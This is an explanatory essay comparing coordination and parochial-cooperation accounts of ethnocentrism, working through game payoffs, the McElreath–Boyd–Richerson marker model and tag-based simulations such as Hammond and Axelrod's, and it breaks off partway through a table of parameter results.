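# Coordination and parochial cooperation as explanations of ethnocentrism

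## What is to be explained, and the games behind the two explanations

Ethnocentrism is the tendency to treat people differently according to whether they belong to one's own group. The group may be an ethnic group with its own language, dress and customs, but people also favour their own group when the groups are arbitrary. Ethnocentrism mostly takes the form of in-group favouritism, in which people choose, help or trust members of their own group more than outsiders. Hostility to outsiders sometimes accompanies this favouritism.

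There are two main evolutionary explanations. One is that the preference helps people find partners who follow the same conventions and avoid those who follow different ones. The other is that it lets people make sacrifices to help their own group while withholding that help from everyone else. Both depend on markers, which are observable traits such as accent, dress or a label that show which group a person belongs to. In *Testing Theories about Ethnic Markers*, Ejstrup, Høgh-Olesen and colleagues describe the resulting debate among evolutionary psychologists and anthropologists over whether ethnic markers evolved to solve problems of coordination or cooperation.

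### Four behaviours under one word

An explanation of one ethnocentric behaviour need not explain the others, so it helps to separate them first. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, sort what researchers have measured into avoidance, trust, favouritism, permission to harm and in-group bias. They define in-group bias as ranking one's own people as better than others, which is an opinion rather than a behaviour, so four behaviours remain to be explained.

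People choose in-group partners. The Bogardus social distance scale, an old survey measure, measures this with questions about whether a respondent would accept a member of another group as a relative by marriage, a friend, a neighbour or a co-worker. People also help in-group members more, for example when they hand out jobs or money. They expect more of in-group members too. They may expect a partner to be kind or honest, or only to do things in the usual way, and these two expectations are easy to confuse. Finally, people may harm outsiders, which means hurting them at some loss to themselves rather than only withholding help. Among the nineteenth-century Iban of Borneo, taking the heads of outsiders was a way to make one's own community flourish, while killing a fellow group member was a transgression comparable to incest.

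Hruschka and Henrich tentatively conclude that out-group hostility may be an independent dimension of ethnocentrism. They report that measures of avoidance, favouritism and in-group bias correlate highly across countries. In a sample of 186 small-scale societies, however, hostility towards other ethnic groups did not correlate with how strongly people belonged to their own.

### Favouritism in groups with no past

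In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) found that boys favoured their own group even when the groups had no history of conflict or competition. They designed their experiments to rule out memories of such a history as the explanation for favouritism. Two open textbooks, FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect* and Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, describe the procedure. The experimenters divided boys aged 14 and 15 into groups with no prior interaction, conflict or practical interest behind them. Each boy then divided points, which he believed would turn into payment, between two other boys, and could never give any to himself. Psychologists call such a group a minimal group.

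The boys chose from matrices that set one recipient's points against another's. *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness*, which uses the same tool, distinguishes four strategies: equal shares, the most for the in-group, the most for both groups together, and the largest gap in the in-group's favour. A person who wants the largest gap might give the in-group recipient 9 points and the out-group recipient 3, even when they could give them 12 and 11. Such a choice moves from helping the in-group towards hurting the out-group.

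Tajfel and Turner (1979) contrast these results with Muzafer Sherif's earlier studies at holiday camps, where the camp authorities had arranged a competition that one group had to lose. They argue that such a conflict is often sufficient for discrimination but not necessary. An explanation that did not rely on history or shared customs therefore seemed necessary, and the models below attempt to provide one. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that participants in the experiment could not use their ordinary grounds for sharing (merit, need, reciprocity), that they typically knew they were in an experiment, and that they may have done what they thought the experimenter wanted. If so, the finding is a weak guide to how strongly people discriminate elsewhere, where they know more about each other.

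### Three games, and what a marker is worth in each

In the tables below, the rows are a player's choices and the columns are the partner's. Each cell gives the player's payoff first and the partner's second.

In a pure coordination game, two players do well if they follow the same convention, and it does not matter which. McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003), in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, give a player 1 + δ for a match and 1 for a mismatch, where δ is the extra value of matching. With δ = 1:

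| Pure coordination | Partner follows A | Partner follows B |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow A** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Follow B** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose half the population follows A and half follows B. Someone who follows A and meets people at random earns 1.5 on average. If nine in ten people with this person's marker also follow A, interacting only with them raises the average to 1.9, so knowing a partner's marker is worth 0.4 per meeting. People can sometimes switch conventions to suit each partner, but McElreath and colleagues have in mind the many norms that people hold unconsciously or use only a few times in their lives, so that a stranger in a new village will make damaging mistakes however willing he is to fit in.

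Wearing a false marker has no benefit here. A follower of B who wears the A group's marker will mostly meet followers of A and earn about 1.1, instead of the 1.9 they would have earned with an honest marker. Their partner loses too, but no one gains from that loss.

In *Social Markers and the Evolution of Reciprocal Exchange*, Nettle and Dunbar (1997) present the prisoner's dilemma as an exchange of gifts. The giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 2, because people tend to give what they have in surplus.

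| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner gives | Partner does not give |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Do not give** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who keeps the gift ends up 1 better off, whatever the partner does. In a single meeting, then, the partner's marker does not change which choice earns more. It does help a player choose whom to meet, since a partner who gives is worth 2 more than one who does not. If a share *p* of partners give, a player who always gives earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which is above zero only when more than half of the partners give. A marker that identifies givers can therefore raise this player's average payoff above zero, but a player who meets the same partners and gives nothing earns 2*p*, which is always 1 more.

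This is also the game in which a player gains by faking a marker. If helpers give to everyone who carries their marker, a non-giver who copies it gets 2 from each of them and gives nothing, whereas without the marker he would get 0.

The stag hunt lies between these two. Both hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who goes after hares gets a smaller meal whatever the other does.

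| Stag hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting the stag is the better choice on average if the partner does the same with a probability above two thirds. With an unknown partner who is equally likely to hunt either, a player should take the hare and its certain 2. If the marker raises the probability to nine in ten, the stag yields 2.7 on average, which is 0.7 more than the hare. The marker therefore changes what the player should do, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

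In *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, Jansson and Eriksson (2015) tested how people use this sort of information in a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. They told players whether their partner had "high" or "low" general trust. In one version the labels came from a measurement, and in another the experimenters assigned them arbitrarily. The partner's label strongly predicted whether a player cooperated, and so did the label that the player was told his partner had seen for him. A marker in a stag hunt therefore works through beliefs on both sides, because each player must expect the other to cooperate and must also believe that the other expects him to cooperate.

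In a stag hunt, a hare hunter benefits from a false marker only if he gets more when his partner hunts stag. In the table, he gets 2 whatever his partner does, so he has no reason to lure anyone after the stag. But if hares were easier to catch while the partner was away, so that the lone hare hunter got 2.5, he would gain 0.5 by passing for a stag hunter.

### The two accounts

On the coordination account, people prefer their own group because partners with the same marker are more likely to share their conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways of acting, such as a rule about how to bargain, inherit or divide household work, that benefits a person only if the partner acts the same way. The account is meant to explain why people choose in-group partners and expect them to do things in the usual way. It treats outsiders as harder to coordinate with but no less deserving, so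 the preference does not depend on generosity towards insiders. The account also gives no reason to harm outsiders, because in a pure coordination game nobody benefits from another person's failure. McElreath and colleagues support it with a mathematical model of how imitation and migration tie markers to conventions.

On the parochial-cooperation account, group preference exists because it directs costly help to the in-group and withholds it from outsiders. The behaviour to explain is helping, and the game is the prisoner's dilemma. Expectations matter in versions where people help because they expect help in return, and matter less in others, such as the well-known simulation by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod. Choosing partners is secondary, because everyone, helper or not, does better among helpers. Harm is also missing from this game, since the worst a player can do to a partner is give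 nothing. The name is easily confused with "parochial altruism", which Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, describe as the hypothesis that "in-group love" and "out-group hate" evolved jointly. Because that hypothesis includes aggression, evidence of favouritism alone does not support it.

### Free riders and the origin of the dispute

The older of the two claims is that markers direct altruism to fellow group members. The sociologist Pierre van den Berghe put it forward around 1980 and based it on kinship. As Van den Berghe (1995) restates it in *Does Race Matter?*, all social animals favour their relatives, ethnic groups are extended families of a sort, and people decide whom to favour by any sign of common descent that is reliable and easy to use. He saw that the sign must be hard to fake. Millions of French and Spanish people wear the Basque beret, so it is not reliable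 evidence of Basque descent, but few people can learn a native accent after puberty.

The kinship part of this argument has a serious flaw. Under Hamilton's rule, the basic result of kin selection theory, natural selection favours an altruistic act when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two individuals, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the altruist. Van den Berghe inferred that altruism should decline in proportion to relatedness but never quite disappear. Brigandt (2001), in *The Homeopathy of Kin Selection*, points out that the rule sets a threshold, below which altruism lowers the altruist's fitness and selection works against it. At a relatedness of 1/64, Brigandt's hypothetical figure for an ethnic group, a gift would have to be worth more than 64 times its cost. The gift in the prisoner's dilemma above is worth twice its cost, so selection would not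 favour giving it even to a full sibling (*r* = 1/2).

Nettle and Dunbar base their model on reciprocity rather than kinship. They started from the problem that exchange is hard to sustain in large, mobile groups, where a free rider (someone who accepts help and gives none) can move from victim to victim. They simulated 100 organisms along a line, which mostly met their neighbours and could remember only the last five rounds. Organisms that gave to everyone except partners they remembered had not given back soon lost out to free riders. They then gave each organism a "dialect" of six numbers. A new type gave only to partners whose dialect matched its own on at least five of the six, copied the dialect of anyone who gave to it, and occasionally changed a number at random. Local dialects formed, and ordinary free riders could no longer invade as long as generations were long enough for the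 dialects to diverge.

They also tried a free rider that copied the dialect of its benefactors. Five of these copiers, placed among 95 dialect users, took over. The dialect users could reliably keep them out only when the chance of changing a number rose from 1% to about 50% per exchange. At that rate, by the time a victim forgot the last theft, its dialect had changed too much for the copier to exploit it again. Real dialects change far more slowly. Nettle and Dunbar still thought the mechanism highly plausible for humans, partly because speech is relatively hard to fake.

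In 2003, McElreath and colleagues turned that weakness into a general objection, drawing on earlier arguments by the biologists William Hamilton and Alan Grafen. Altruism can evolve only if altruists receive more than their share of other altruists' help. A marker ensures this only while it is correlated with altruism, and nothing maintains that correlation. Once some people have the marker without being altruistic, they receive help without giving it and multiply until the marker no longer identifies altruists. If ethnic markers nevertheless persist, they must have some other function. Coordination is a candidate because people gain nothing by copying the marker without the behaviour.

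How damaging this is depends on how easily someone can have the marker without the behaviour. Cohen (2012), in *The Evolution of Tag-Based Cooperation in Humans*, replies that cooperators who go by such markers spread and resist free riders in a number of later models, across a range of population structures and costs, and proposes that accent could be such a marker in humans. *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* treats cheating as a problem for the coordination account too. It is hard to see why it would be in pure coordination, but few real dealings are pure, and a trader who shares my conventions about bargaining may still cheat me on the goods.

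McElreath and colleagues accept that people make sacrifices to help their own group, but they attribute this help to punishment. Suppose that neighbours take 2 from anyone who refuses to give in the gift game. Refusing then yields 0 if the partner gives and −2 if the partner refuses, while giving yields 1 and −1, so giving is best whatever the partner does. Punishment can sustain many other rules in the same way, and a newcomer does best to follow whichever rule the locals enforce, so the situation becomes a coordination game again. Markers can then come to show who lives under which rule, and people may well use them to choose whom to cooperate with, although the cooperation still depends on punishment.

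## The coordination model: preferring partners who share one's conventions

McElreath and colleagues set out to show that markers can arise and persist among people who never make sacrifices for anyone. They assume that people do better with partners who share their beliefs about proper behaviour, tend to deal with others who look or sound like themselves, and imitate those who are doing well. Because the coordination account is meant to explain the tendency to deal with similar people, they also argue that natural selection would produce it.

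### The rules of the model

The population consists of several large groups, and in each period everyone meets one other member of their group. A group here is more like a village than an ethnic group, since its members may carry different markers. Everyone follows convention 1 or 0 and carries marker 1 or 0. As in the pure coordination game above, each person gets 1 + δ if the partners' conventions match and 1 if they don't. People can see a partner's marker before they meet, but not the partner's convention.

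The parameter *e* sets how much the marker guides the choice of partner. With probability *e*, a person meets someone at random, and otherwise they meet someone with their own marker. A lower *e* therefore means a stronger preference for partners with the same marker, and at *e* = 0 people meet only such partners.

After the meetings, people copy one another. The chance that a person is copied is proportional to their payoff relative to the group average, so any combination of convention and marker with an above-average payoff becomes more common. Migrants from neighbouring groups then replace a fraction *m* of each group. Finally, at a rate *r*, people take their convention from one person and their marker from another, which McElreath and colleagues call recombination. This weakens any link between conventions and markers without changing how common each convention or marker is.

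### The equations for convention, marker and covariance

Let *p*₁ be the share of a group that follows convention 1, *p*₀ the share that follows convention 0, and *q*₁ the share that carries marker 1. The covariance *D* between the marker and the convention is the share of people who have both convention 1 and marker 1, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated (*p*₁*q*₁). *R* is the corresponding correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. *U* is the variance of the convention, *p*₁*p*₀, which is largest when the group is evenly split between the two conventions.

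Copying changes the share of people who follow convention 1 by

Δ*p*₁ = δ*U*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *e*)*R*²]

If convention 1 is in the majority, *p*₁ − *p*₀ is positive and the convention spreads, because its followers match their partners more often. The term in square brackets is the fraction of this advantage that remains when people use markers. If the marker carries no information about conventions (*R* = 0), the term is 1 and the majority keeps its full advantage. With *R*² = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, it falls to 0.19, because followers of the minority convention mostly pair with each other and so lose little by being in the minority.

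The share of people with marker 1 changes by approximately

Δ*q*₁ ≈ 2δ*D*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)(1 − *e*/2)

This approximation holds while the covariance is small. A marker has no direct effect on payoffs, but if its carriers follow the majority convention more often than other people do, they earn more, and people who imitate them copy the marker too. The marker spreads this way even when all meetings are random, and twice as fast at *e* = 0, because the carriers then also meet one another.

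Migration changes the covariance within a group by

Δ*D* = *m*[*D̄* − *D* + (*p̄*₁ − *p*₁)(*q̄*₁ − *q*₁)]

where the bars denote averages in the neighbouring groups that send migrants. The difference *D̄* − *D* pulls the group's covariance towards that of its neighbours. The product at the end creates covariance where there was none. Suppose the neighbours follow convention 1 less often and also carry marker 1 less often. Both factors are then negative and their product is positive, since the newcomers tend to bring convention 0 and marker 0 together. If the groups differ only in their conventions, or only in their markers, the product is zero and migration creates no link.

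Copying also strengthens a weak covariance between marker and convention, because people with the most common combination meet matching partners more often and earn more. Recombination reduces this covariance in proportion to *r*. McElreath and colleagues could not solve the combined equations analytically, so they simulated them.

### What a marker is worth after two groups mix

The effect of migration is easiest to see in their example of two groups that mix completely. In one group, 90% of people follow convention 1 and 90% carry marker 1. In the other, 10% follow the convention and 10% carry the marker. The marker and the convention are unrelated within each group, so the marker doesn't help predict what anyone there will do. Efferson and Lalive present the same example as head counts in *the evolution of ethnic markers in the lab*. Of 100 people in the first group, 81 have both convention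 1 and marker 1, 9 have only the convention, 9 have only the marker and 1 has neither. In the second group, 1 person has both, 9 have only the convention, 9 have only the marker and 81 have neither.

When the groups merge, 82 of the 200 people have convention 1 with marker 1, and another 82 have convention 0 with marker 0. These make up 82% of the population, and the remaining 18% have one of the two mixed combinations. Nobody has changed convention or marker, yet the covariance has gone from 0 to 0.16 and the correlation from 0 to 0.64. (The migration equation is accurate only for small *m*, so for complete mixing one has to count directly.)

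The expected payoffs follow from these counts. Of the 100 people who carry marker 1, 82 follow convention 1. Someone with convention 1 and marker 1 therefore has a 0.82 probability of sharing a convention with a partner who carries the same marker, compared with 0.5 for a random partner and 0.18 for a partner with the other marker. The 18% of people with a mixed combination are more likely to share a convention with a partner who carries the other marker.

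| Partner | Expected payoff for the 82% | Expected payoff for the other 18% |
|---|---|---|
| **Same marker** | 1 + 0.82δ | 1 + 0.18δ |
| **Random** | 1 + 0.5δ | 1 + 0.5δ |
| **Different marker** | 1 + 0.18δ | 1 + 0.82δ |

Before the groups mix, a follower of convention 1 in the first group has an expected payoff of 1 + 0.9δ from interacting with anyone nearby. Mixing reduces this to 1 + 0.5δ, and choosing partners by marker recovers most of the loss.

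### Why selection would favour the preference

McElreath and colleagues treat *e* and *r* as features of human psychology. They give a verbal argument that, other things being equal, natural selection will favour mutations that lower both, and the payoffs in the example support it.

Members of the 82% earn 1 + (0.82 − 0.32*e*)δ on average, which rises as *e* falls. Members of the 18% earn 1 + (0.18 + 0.32*e*)δ, so they do worse with a stronger preference. If a mutation that lowers *e* is equally likely to occur in anyone, its carriers earn 1 + (0.70 − 0.20*e*)δ on average, so selection favours it. The same calculation for any group gives an average payoff of 1 + δ[*p*₁² + *p*₀² + 2(1 − *e*)*R*²*U*]. A lower *e* therefore raises the average payoff whenever markers and conventions are correlated at all, though only slightly when the correlation is weak.

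Lowering *r* is beneficial for a related reason. A learner who copies both traits from one random person has an 82% chance of ending up with a common combination, compared with 50% for a learner who copies them from two random people. If people meet only partners with their own marker, the first learner's expected payoff is 1 + 0.70δ and the second's is 1 + 0.5δ. If they meet partners at random, both have an expected payoff of 1 + 0.5δ. Copying the two traits together therefore helps only people who already choose partners by marker.

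A preference benefits people only once markers are useful, but the argument is not circular, because markers can become useful without a preference. The migration equation does not contain *e*, so where neighbouring groups already differ in both markers and conventions, migration links the two even if everyone meets at random. A slight preference can then begin to benefit people. The model does need some initial difference in markers, which could be an accident of history.

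McElreath and colleagues note that other demands on social learning and interaction may keep selection from reducing *e* and *r* to zero. For example, a person who copies everything from one model cannot learn cooking from one neighbour and bargaining from another.

### When markers form and when they fail

In one of their simulations, convention 1 starts at 55% in one group and 45% in the other. Most people in both groups carry the same marker, 80% in one and 70% in the other. People who follow the more common convention in their group do better, so the groups' conventions diverge. Migration between the groups creates a small covariance between convention and marker. Each marker then spreads where its associated convention is common, which makes the groups more different and lets migration create more covariance. Eventually each group has its own convention and its own marker, although both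 began with the same majority marker.

Markers fail to form if the groups do not keep different conventions, which happens when migration is too strong or when the same convention is common everywhere at the start. In their simulations, McElreath and colleagues never found lasting differences in markers without lasting differences in behaviour. But groups can keep different conventions for good without any visible sign to distinguish them. This can happen if people often take their marker and convention from different sources, because recombination then destroys the covariance between the two faster than migration and copying can rebuild it. It can also happen if people meet too much at random, because copying then does too little to tie markers to conventions.

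Markers are more likely to emerge when there are more groups. With random starting conditions, they emerged more often among six groups than between two, mainly because two groups are more likely to start with similar conventions.

Markers need separate groups to arise, since their link to conventions depends on migration between places that differ. They can sometimes persist after the groups have mixed. When McElreath and colleagues set both *e* and *r* to zero, migration mixed the two groups until they were identical, but people with different markers continued to follow different conventions side by side. With a perfect correlation and perfect sorting, the square bracket in the equation for conventions is zero, so the majority convention has no advantage and cannot drive out the other. If *e* is slightly above zero, the advantage returns. Mixed populations are therefore stable only when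 *e* and *r* are very small, although they can last a long time with somewhat larger values. McElreath and colleagues suggest that mixed populations would survive more easily if the two types also made their living in different ways.

The pure coordination game is a special case because neither convention is better than the other. McElreath and colleagues also ran simulations with unequal conventions and still regularly got marked groups. They conclude that any stable convention may become marked, whether or not it is good for the people who follow it.

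### Predictions about psychology and geography

McElreath and colleagues derive two predictions about psychology from the evolution of *e* and *r*. People in marked communities should prefer to interact with people who share their marker, at least when they need to coordinate. They should also acquire at least some norms and markers together and keep them together for much of their lives. McElreath and colleagues concede that the process they describe is unlikely to work if people do not learn this way.

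McElreath and colleagues made three further predictions about where markers should be found and how they should develop. One was that ethnic differences should be stronger near a boundary than deep inside a group's territory. In their model, they arranged ten groups in a ring, with convention 1 common on one side and rare on the other, and found a substantial correlation between marker and convention only in the groups between the two regions. Deep inside each region, neighbours are alike, so migration creates no covariance between marker and convention. They suggested testing this prediction on a large people such as the Kikuyu of Kenya, who border many different groups, but considered the field data available in 2003 inadequate.

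Boundaries between markers should also coincide with boundaries between norms that are conventions, such as those on inheritance and child rearing. Other things, such as a type of pot, may spread across the boundary or stop short of it.

Lastly, the traits that differ most at the start should become markers first. Suppose two isolated peoples each sent migrants to the same place. The populations the migrants left behind show roughly how much the two groups differed on arrival, and a researcher could check whether the largest of those differences later became markers.

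### Gil-White on the cost of dealing across norms

If people learn to avoid the problems caused by mismatched conventions, they may also come to think of ethnic groups as though they were biological species. Gil-White (2001), in *Are Ethnic Groups Biological "Species" to the Human Brain?*, argues that people do treat ethnic groups this way, and that natural selection favoured this mistake because it was useful.

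His argument begins with conformity, the tendency of people to adopt the norms around them. Because of it, neighbouring populations settle on different sets of rules. Someone who deals with a person from another population wastes time and effort because the two expect to follow different rules. The loss is especially large in marriage, which in small societies can tie two families together for a long time. Parents therefore learn to marry their children to people who share their norms. As a result, nearly everyone who has mastered those norms was born to parents who had mastered them too, so the norms look as if they were inherited by blood. Groups also begin to display their membership, because everyone benefits if others can tell whose rules they follow.

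According to Gil-White, thinking of a group as a species benefits people by encouraging them to avoid outsiders and by helping them predict what outsiders will do when they cannot avoid them. People who believe that all members of a group share a hidden nature will generalise from one member to the rest, and can learn the group's norms from a few encounters that go badly. Prediction is an important addition to McElreath and colleagues' model, in which people use markers only to choose partners.

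To test how the Torguud, a group of Mongol herders, think about descent, Gil-White asked them about a child born to Mongol parents but raised from infancy among Kazakhs, who never learns of the adoption. Some respondents insisted the child would remain somewhat Mongol in character. When he changed the question to an adoption between two Torguud clans, all 14 respondents eventually said the child would be exactly like the adopting clan. The clans are close-knit and most people marry within them, but their customs hardly differ, and parents do not object if their child marries into another clan.

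The contrast fits Gil-White's view that people reserve this way of thinking for groups with different norms. It does not show that the harm from miscoordination produced this way of thinking, because Mongols and Kazakhs also differ in religion, and parents forbid marriage between them. Gil-White thinks the rule against intermarriage may trigger the belief that the other group has a different nature.

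### When people can follow more than one convention

In the 2003 model, each person has one convention and uses it with everyone, so people can avoid a mismatch only by avoiding partners who have a different convention. Bunce and McElreath (2017), in *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, identify a related shortcoming of the earlier models, in which people deal with outsiders only because the modeller makes them and gain nothing from it that they could not get within their own group. Yet people nearly everywhere choose to trade and work with other groups.

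Bunce and McElreath point out that people can coordinate by using the other group's norm, though this may be psychologically difficult if they hold their own norm deeply. Let *c* be the resulting loss in payoff. Someone who adapts to an outsider gets 1 + δ − *c*, compared with 1 + δ from a partner who shares their norm and 1 from a mismatch. Adapting is better than a mismatch whenever *c* is less than δ. If *c* is zero, there is no reason to prefer one's own group.

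Who adapts depends on bargaining power. If many residents want to deal with a few visitors, the residents compete by offering to do things the visitors' way. Bunce and McElreath studied the Matsigenka, an indigenous people of Amazonian Peru who sometimes trade with neighbouring Mestizo colonists, work for them or attend their schools. Even frequent voluntary trade and wage labour did little to shift the Matsigenka towards Mestizo norms, but those who had attended Mestizo schools were more likely to hold them. Bunce and McElreath attribute the difference mainly to how much bargaining power the Matsigenka have in each setting, though they accept that other mechanisms probably contribute.

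People can also develop a separate convention for dealing with outsiders. In *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2020) simulated 500 agents playing the pure coordination game with δ = 0.5. Each agent had a fixed marker and learned separately how to act with partners who did and did not share it. Agents learned from their own payoffs rather than by imitation, repeating an action if its payoff exceeded a personal aspiration and avoiding it if the payoff fell short. With aspirations between 1 and 1.25, nearly all meetings ended in coordination. Agents with the same marker settled on a convention among themselves, and the population settled on one for meetings between the two groups. Agents matched only about half the time when aspirations were lower, because any outcome met them, or higher, because they were too hard to meet.

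Group-specific conventions emerged only within a narrow range of aspirations, and mixing in enough agents with aspirations outside that range weakened or destroyed them. Ozaita and colleagues also disagree with the 2003 results on two points. When one convention paid more than the other, their agents all adopted the better one and ignored markers, and dividing the population into separate groups added little. They attribute these differences to their agents learning from their own payoffs and having markers that cannot change. The claim that any stable convention may become marked therefore depends on how people learn.

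Gabriel, Bell and Smaldino (2026), in *The evolution of identity signals for co-ordination in diverse societies*, examine people who want to coordinate but prefer different conventions, using greetings as an example. Two people get nothing if they greet each other differently. If they use the same greeting, both gain, but the one who prefers it gains more. Pairs form at random, so nobody can use a marker to avoid anyone.

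Without markers, the simulated population usually ended up either with everyone using one greeting, usually the majority's, or with each type using its own favourite and failing to coordinate with the other type. When agents could display a marker and choose their greeting according to their partner's marker, they usually learned to use their favourite with their own type and one shared greeting with the other type. The shared greeting was more likely to be the larger type's favourite. No simulation with markers ended with the two types persistently failing to coordinate. A version in which agents could also choose partners by marker gave similar results.

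These payoffs imply that the two groups should differ in how much they prefer their own members, although Gabriel and colleagues do not put it in these terms. If everyone uses the majority's greeting between groups, members of the majority get the same payoff from outsiders as from insiders and have no reason to prefer either, while members of the minority get less from outsiders and should still prefer their own group. So once people can adapt to one another, the coordination account predicts in-group favouritism mainly in those who have to adapt.

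### What the payoffs imply about outsiders

McElreath and colleagues state that people should prefer partners with their own marker when they need to coordinate. They also restrict the model to situations in which people cannot tell a partner's convention in advance. They do not work out what should happen without this restriction, but the answer follows from the payoffs. In the mixing example, a stranger with the right marker is worth 1 + 0.82δ to someone among the 82%. An outsider known to share this person's convention is worth 1 + δ, so the person should choose the outsider. If everyone shares the same convention, every partner is worth 1 + δ and markers are irrelevant.

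Gil-White discusses a case that seems to contradict the coordination model. The Jews of Weimar Germany had largely adopted German speech, dress and customs, and for most purposes posed no risk of miscoordination, yet many Germans came to regard them as alien by nature. He also cites a medieval Chinese ruler who tried to exterminate a people that had become indistinguishable from the Chinese. In his view, the human mind responds to descent and marriage within the group because these once reliably indicated foreign norms, and it still responds to them in states where they no longer indicate such norms.

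This is possible, but it makes the coordination account harder to test. If the evolved preference persists where conventions are shared, favouritism between people with the same conventions is no longer evidence against it. Gil-White's explanation also covers only the belief that the group was different, not the decision to kill its members.

The coordination game does not explain that decision, because no player in it gains from a partner's loss. McElreath and colleagues do not discuss hostility to outsiders as such. They mention military cooperation, but attribute it to norms that groups enforce by punishment and that spread through competition between groups.

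The payoffs still leave one possible motive for driving outsiders away. In an evenly split group where people meet at random, a follower of convention 1 earns 1 + 0.5δ. If all the followers of convention 0 left, this would rise to 1 + δ. But anyone who expelled an outsider would bear the whole burden and share the benefit with everyone who stayed. The motive also weakens as markers become more reliable, because people who can already avoid mismatched partners have little to gain from expelling them.

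## The simulation model: helping one's own colour and no one else

In the coordination model, nobody makes a sacrifice for anyone. Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, study agents that have no conventions to share and always sacrifice something when they help. They wanted to know whether these agents would evolve to help only their own kind if they could just as easily evolve to help everyone, nobody or only outsiders. An earlier simulation by Axelrod and two other colleagues could not answer this because its agents had to help others exactly like themselves.

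### An earlier model in which identical agents had to help

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, gave each of 100 agents a tolerance and a tag, the usual word for a marker in simulations. Both were numbers, and the tag lay between 0 and 1. In every generation, an agent met three others at random and could give up 0.1 points to add 1 point to the score of each. It helped another agent if their tags differed by no more than its own tolerance. An agent with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02 would help one tagged 0.51 but not one tagged 0.60. Agents remembered nothing and rarely met twice, so they could not return help or punish a refusal. Those with higher scores left more offspring, which inherited their tag and tolerance apart from occasional mutations.

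Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents gave in 73.6% of meetings, although the rate rose and fell in cycles. A cluster of agents who had nearly identical tags and helped one another would grow to 75–80% of the population. Their tolerance then drifted upwards until a mutant appeared whose tag was close enough to receive their help but whose tolerance was too low to return it. The mutant's descendants shared a tag, so they helped each other, and they replaced the old cluster. The giving rate stayed near 74% up to a cost of giving of 0.3, then fell to 25% at 0.5 and 2% at 0.6.

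Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that the rules forced much of this cooperation. Tolerance could not fall below zero, and the difference between two identical tags is zero, so agents with the same tag always helped each other. Within ten generations of a cluster becoming dominant, about 97% of its members had exactly the same tag. When Roberts and Sherratt let tolerance become negative, so that an agent could refuse to help anyone, the giving rate fell from 73.6% to 1.48%.

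In a reply printed with the objection, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod agreed that identical agents had to give. But they argued that Roberts and Sherratt had biased mutation too strongly towards agents that never give. With less bias, they wrote, cooperation still emerged, and how much depended on the cost, the number of meetings and the way agents reproduced. They gave no rates for these versions, so it is hard to judge how much cooperation was left.

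Hammond and Axelrod's later results mostly support the objection. Agents in these simulations could refuse to help their own kind. When they met at random, only 22% helped their own kind, and fewer than a fifth favoured their own kind over others. Favouritism became common only when agents lived and reproduced next to one another.

### The rules

The model runs on a grid of 50 × 50 sites. Opposite edges join, so every site has four neighbours. Each agent inherits one of four colours, a rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour, and a separate rule for whether to help neighbours of other colours. An agent's colour does not determine its rules, so a red agent can receive help from red neighbours without helping anyone.

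The two rules combine into four strategies. The names below are from a later version of the program, in Hartshorn's *Agent-Based Model for the Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2012). The last column gives each strategy's share of the population at the end of Hammond and Axelrod's runs.

| Strategy | Helps own colour | Helps other colours | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 76% |
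| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes | 13% |
| Selfish | No | No | 9% |
| Traitorous | No | Yes | 2% |

The grid starts empty, and each period has four steps:

1. Immigration: one agent with random traits appears at a random empty site.
2. Interaction: every agent starts the period with a 12% chance of reproducing. Each pair of neighbours then plays the prisoner's dilemma once. Helping lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3.
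3. Reproduction: the agents take turns in random order, and each reproduces with the probability it has after step 2. The offspring occupies an empty site next to its parent. If there is no such site, the agent cannot reproduce. Each inherited trait has a 0.5% chance of mutating.
4. Death: each agent has a 10% chance of dying, which frees its site.

An agent that exchanges help with all four neighbours gains 2 percentage points from each, which gives it a 20% chance of reproducing. A selfish agent has a 24% chance if all four neighbours help it and 12% if none do. An agent that helps all four neighbours and gets no help back has an 8% chance.

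Agents cannot choose whom they meet, remember past meetings or copy a successful neighbour. A strategy spreads only by inheritance, when its carriers have more offspring. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentric Behavior* (2003), an earlier version of the study, Axelrod and Hammond write that this inheritance could be genetic, cultural or, most plausibly, both.

### How much ethnocentrism evolves

Hammond and Axelrod ran the model ten times for 2,000 periods each and averaged the results over the last 100. In those periods, 76% of agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25% expected if selection favoured no strategy over another. Agents helped on 74% of the occasions when they could.

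Most agents refuse to help three of the four colours, but help is still common because offspring settle beside their parents, so 79% of meetings are between agents of the same colour. Axelrod and Hammond report that agents help in 90% of these meetings and in 16% of meetings between colours, which gives 0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.16, or about 74% overall. If the colours were evenly mixed, a quarter of meetings would be within a colour, and the same behaviour would lead to help in only about 35% of meetings.

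They also halved and doubled the main parameters one at a time:

| Setting | Ethnocentric agents | Help given |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 74.2% |
| Cost of 0.5 points | 76.0% | 77.8% |
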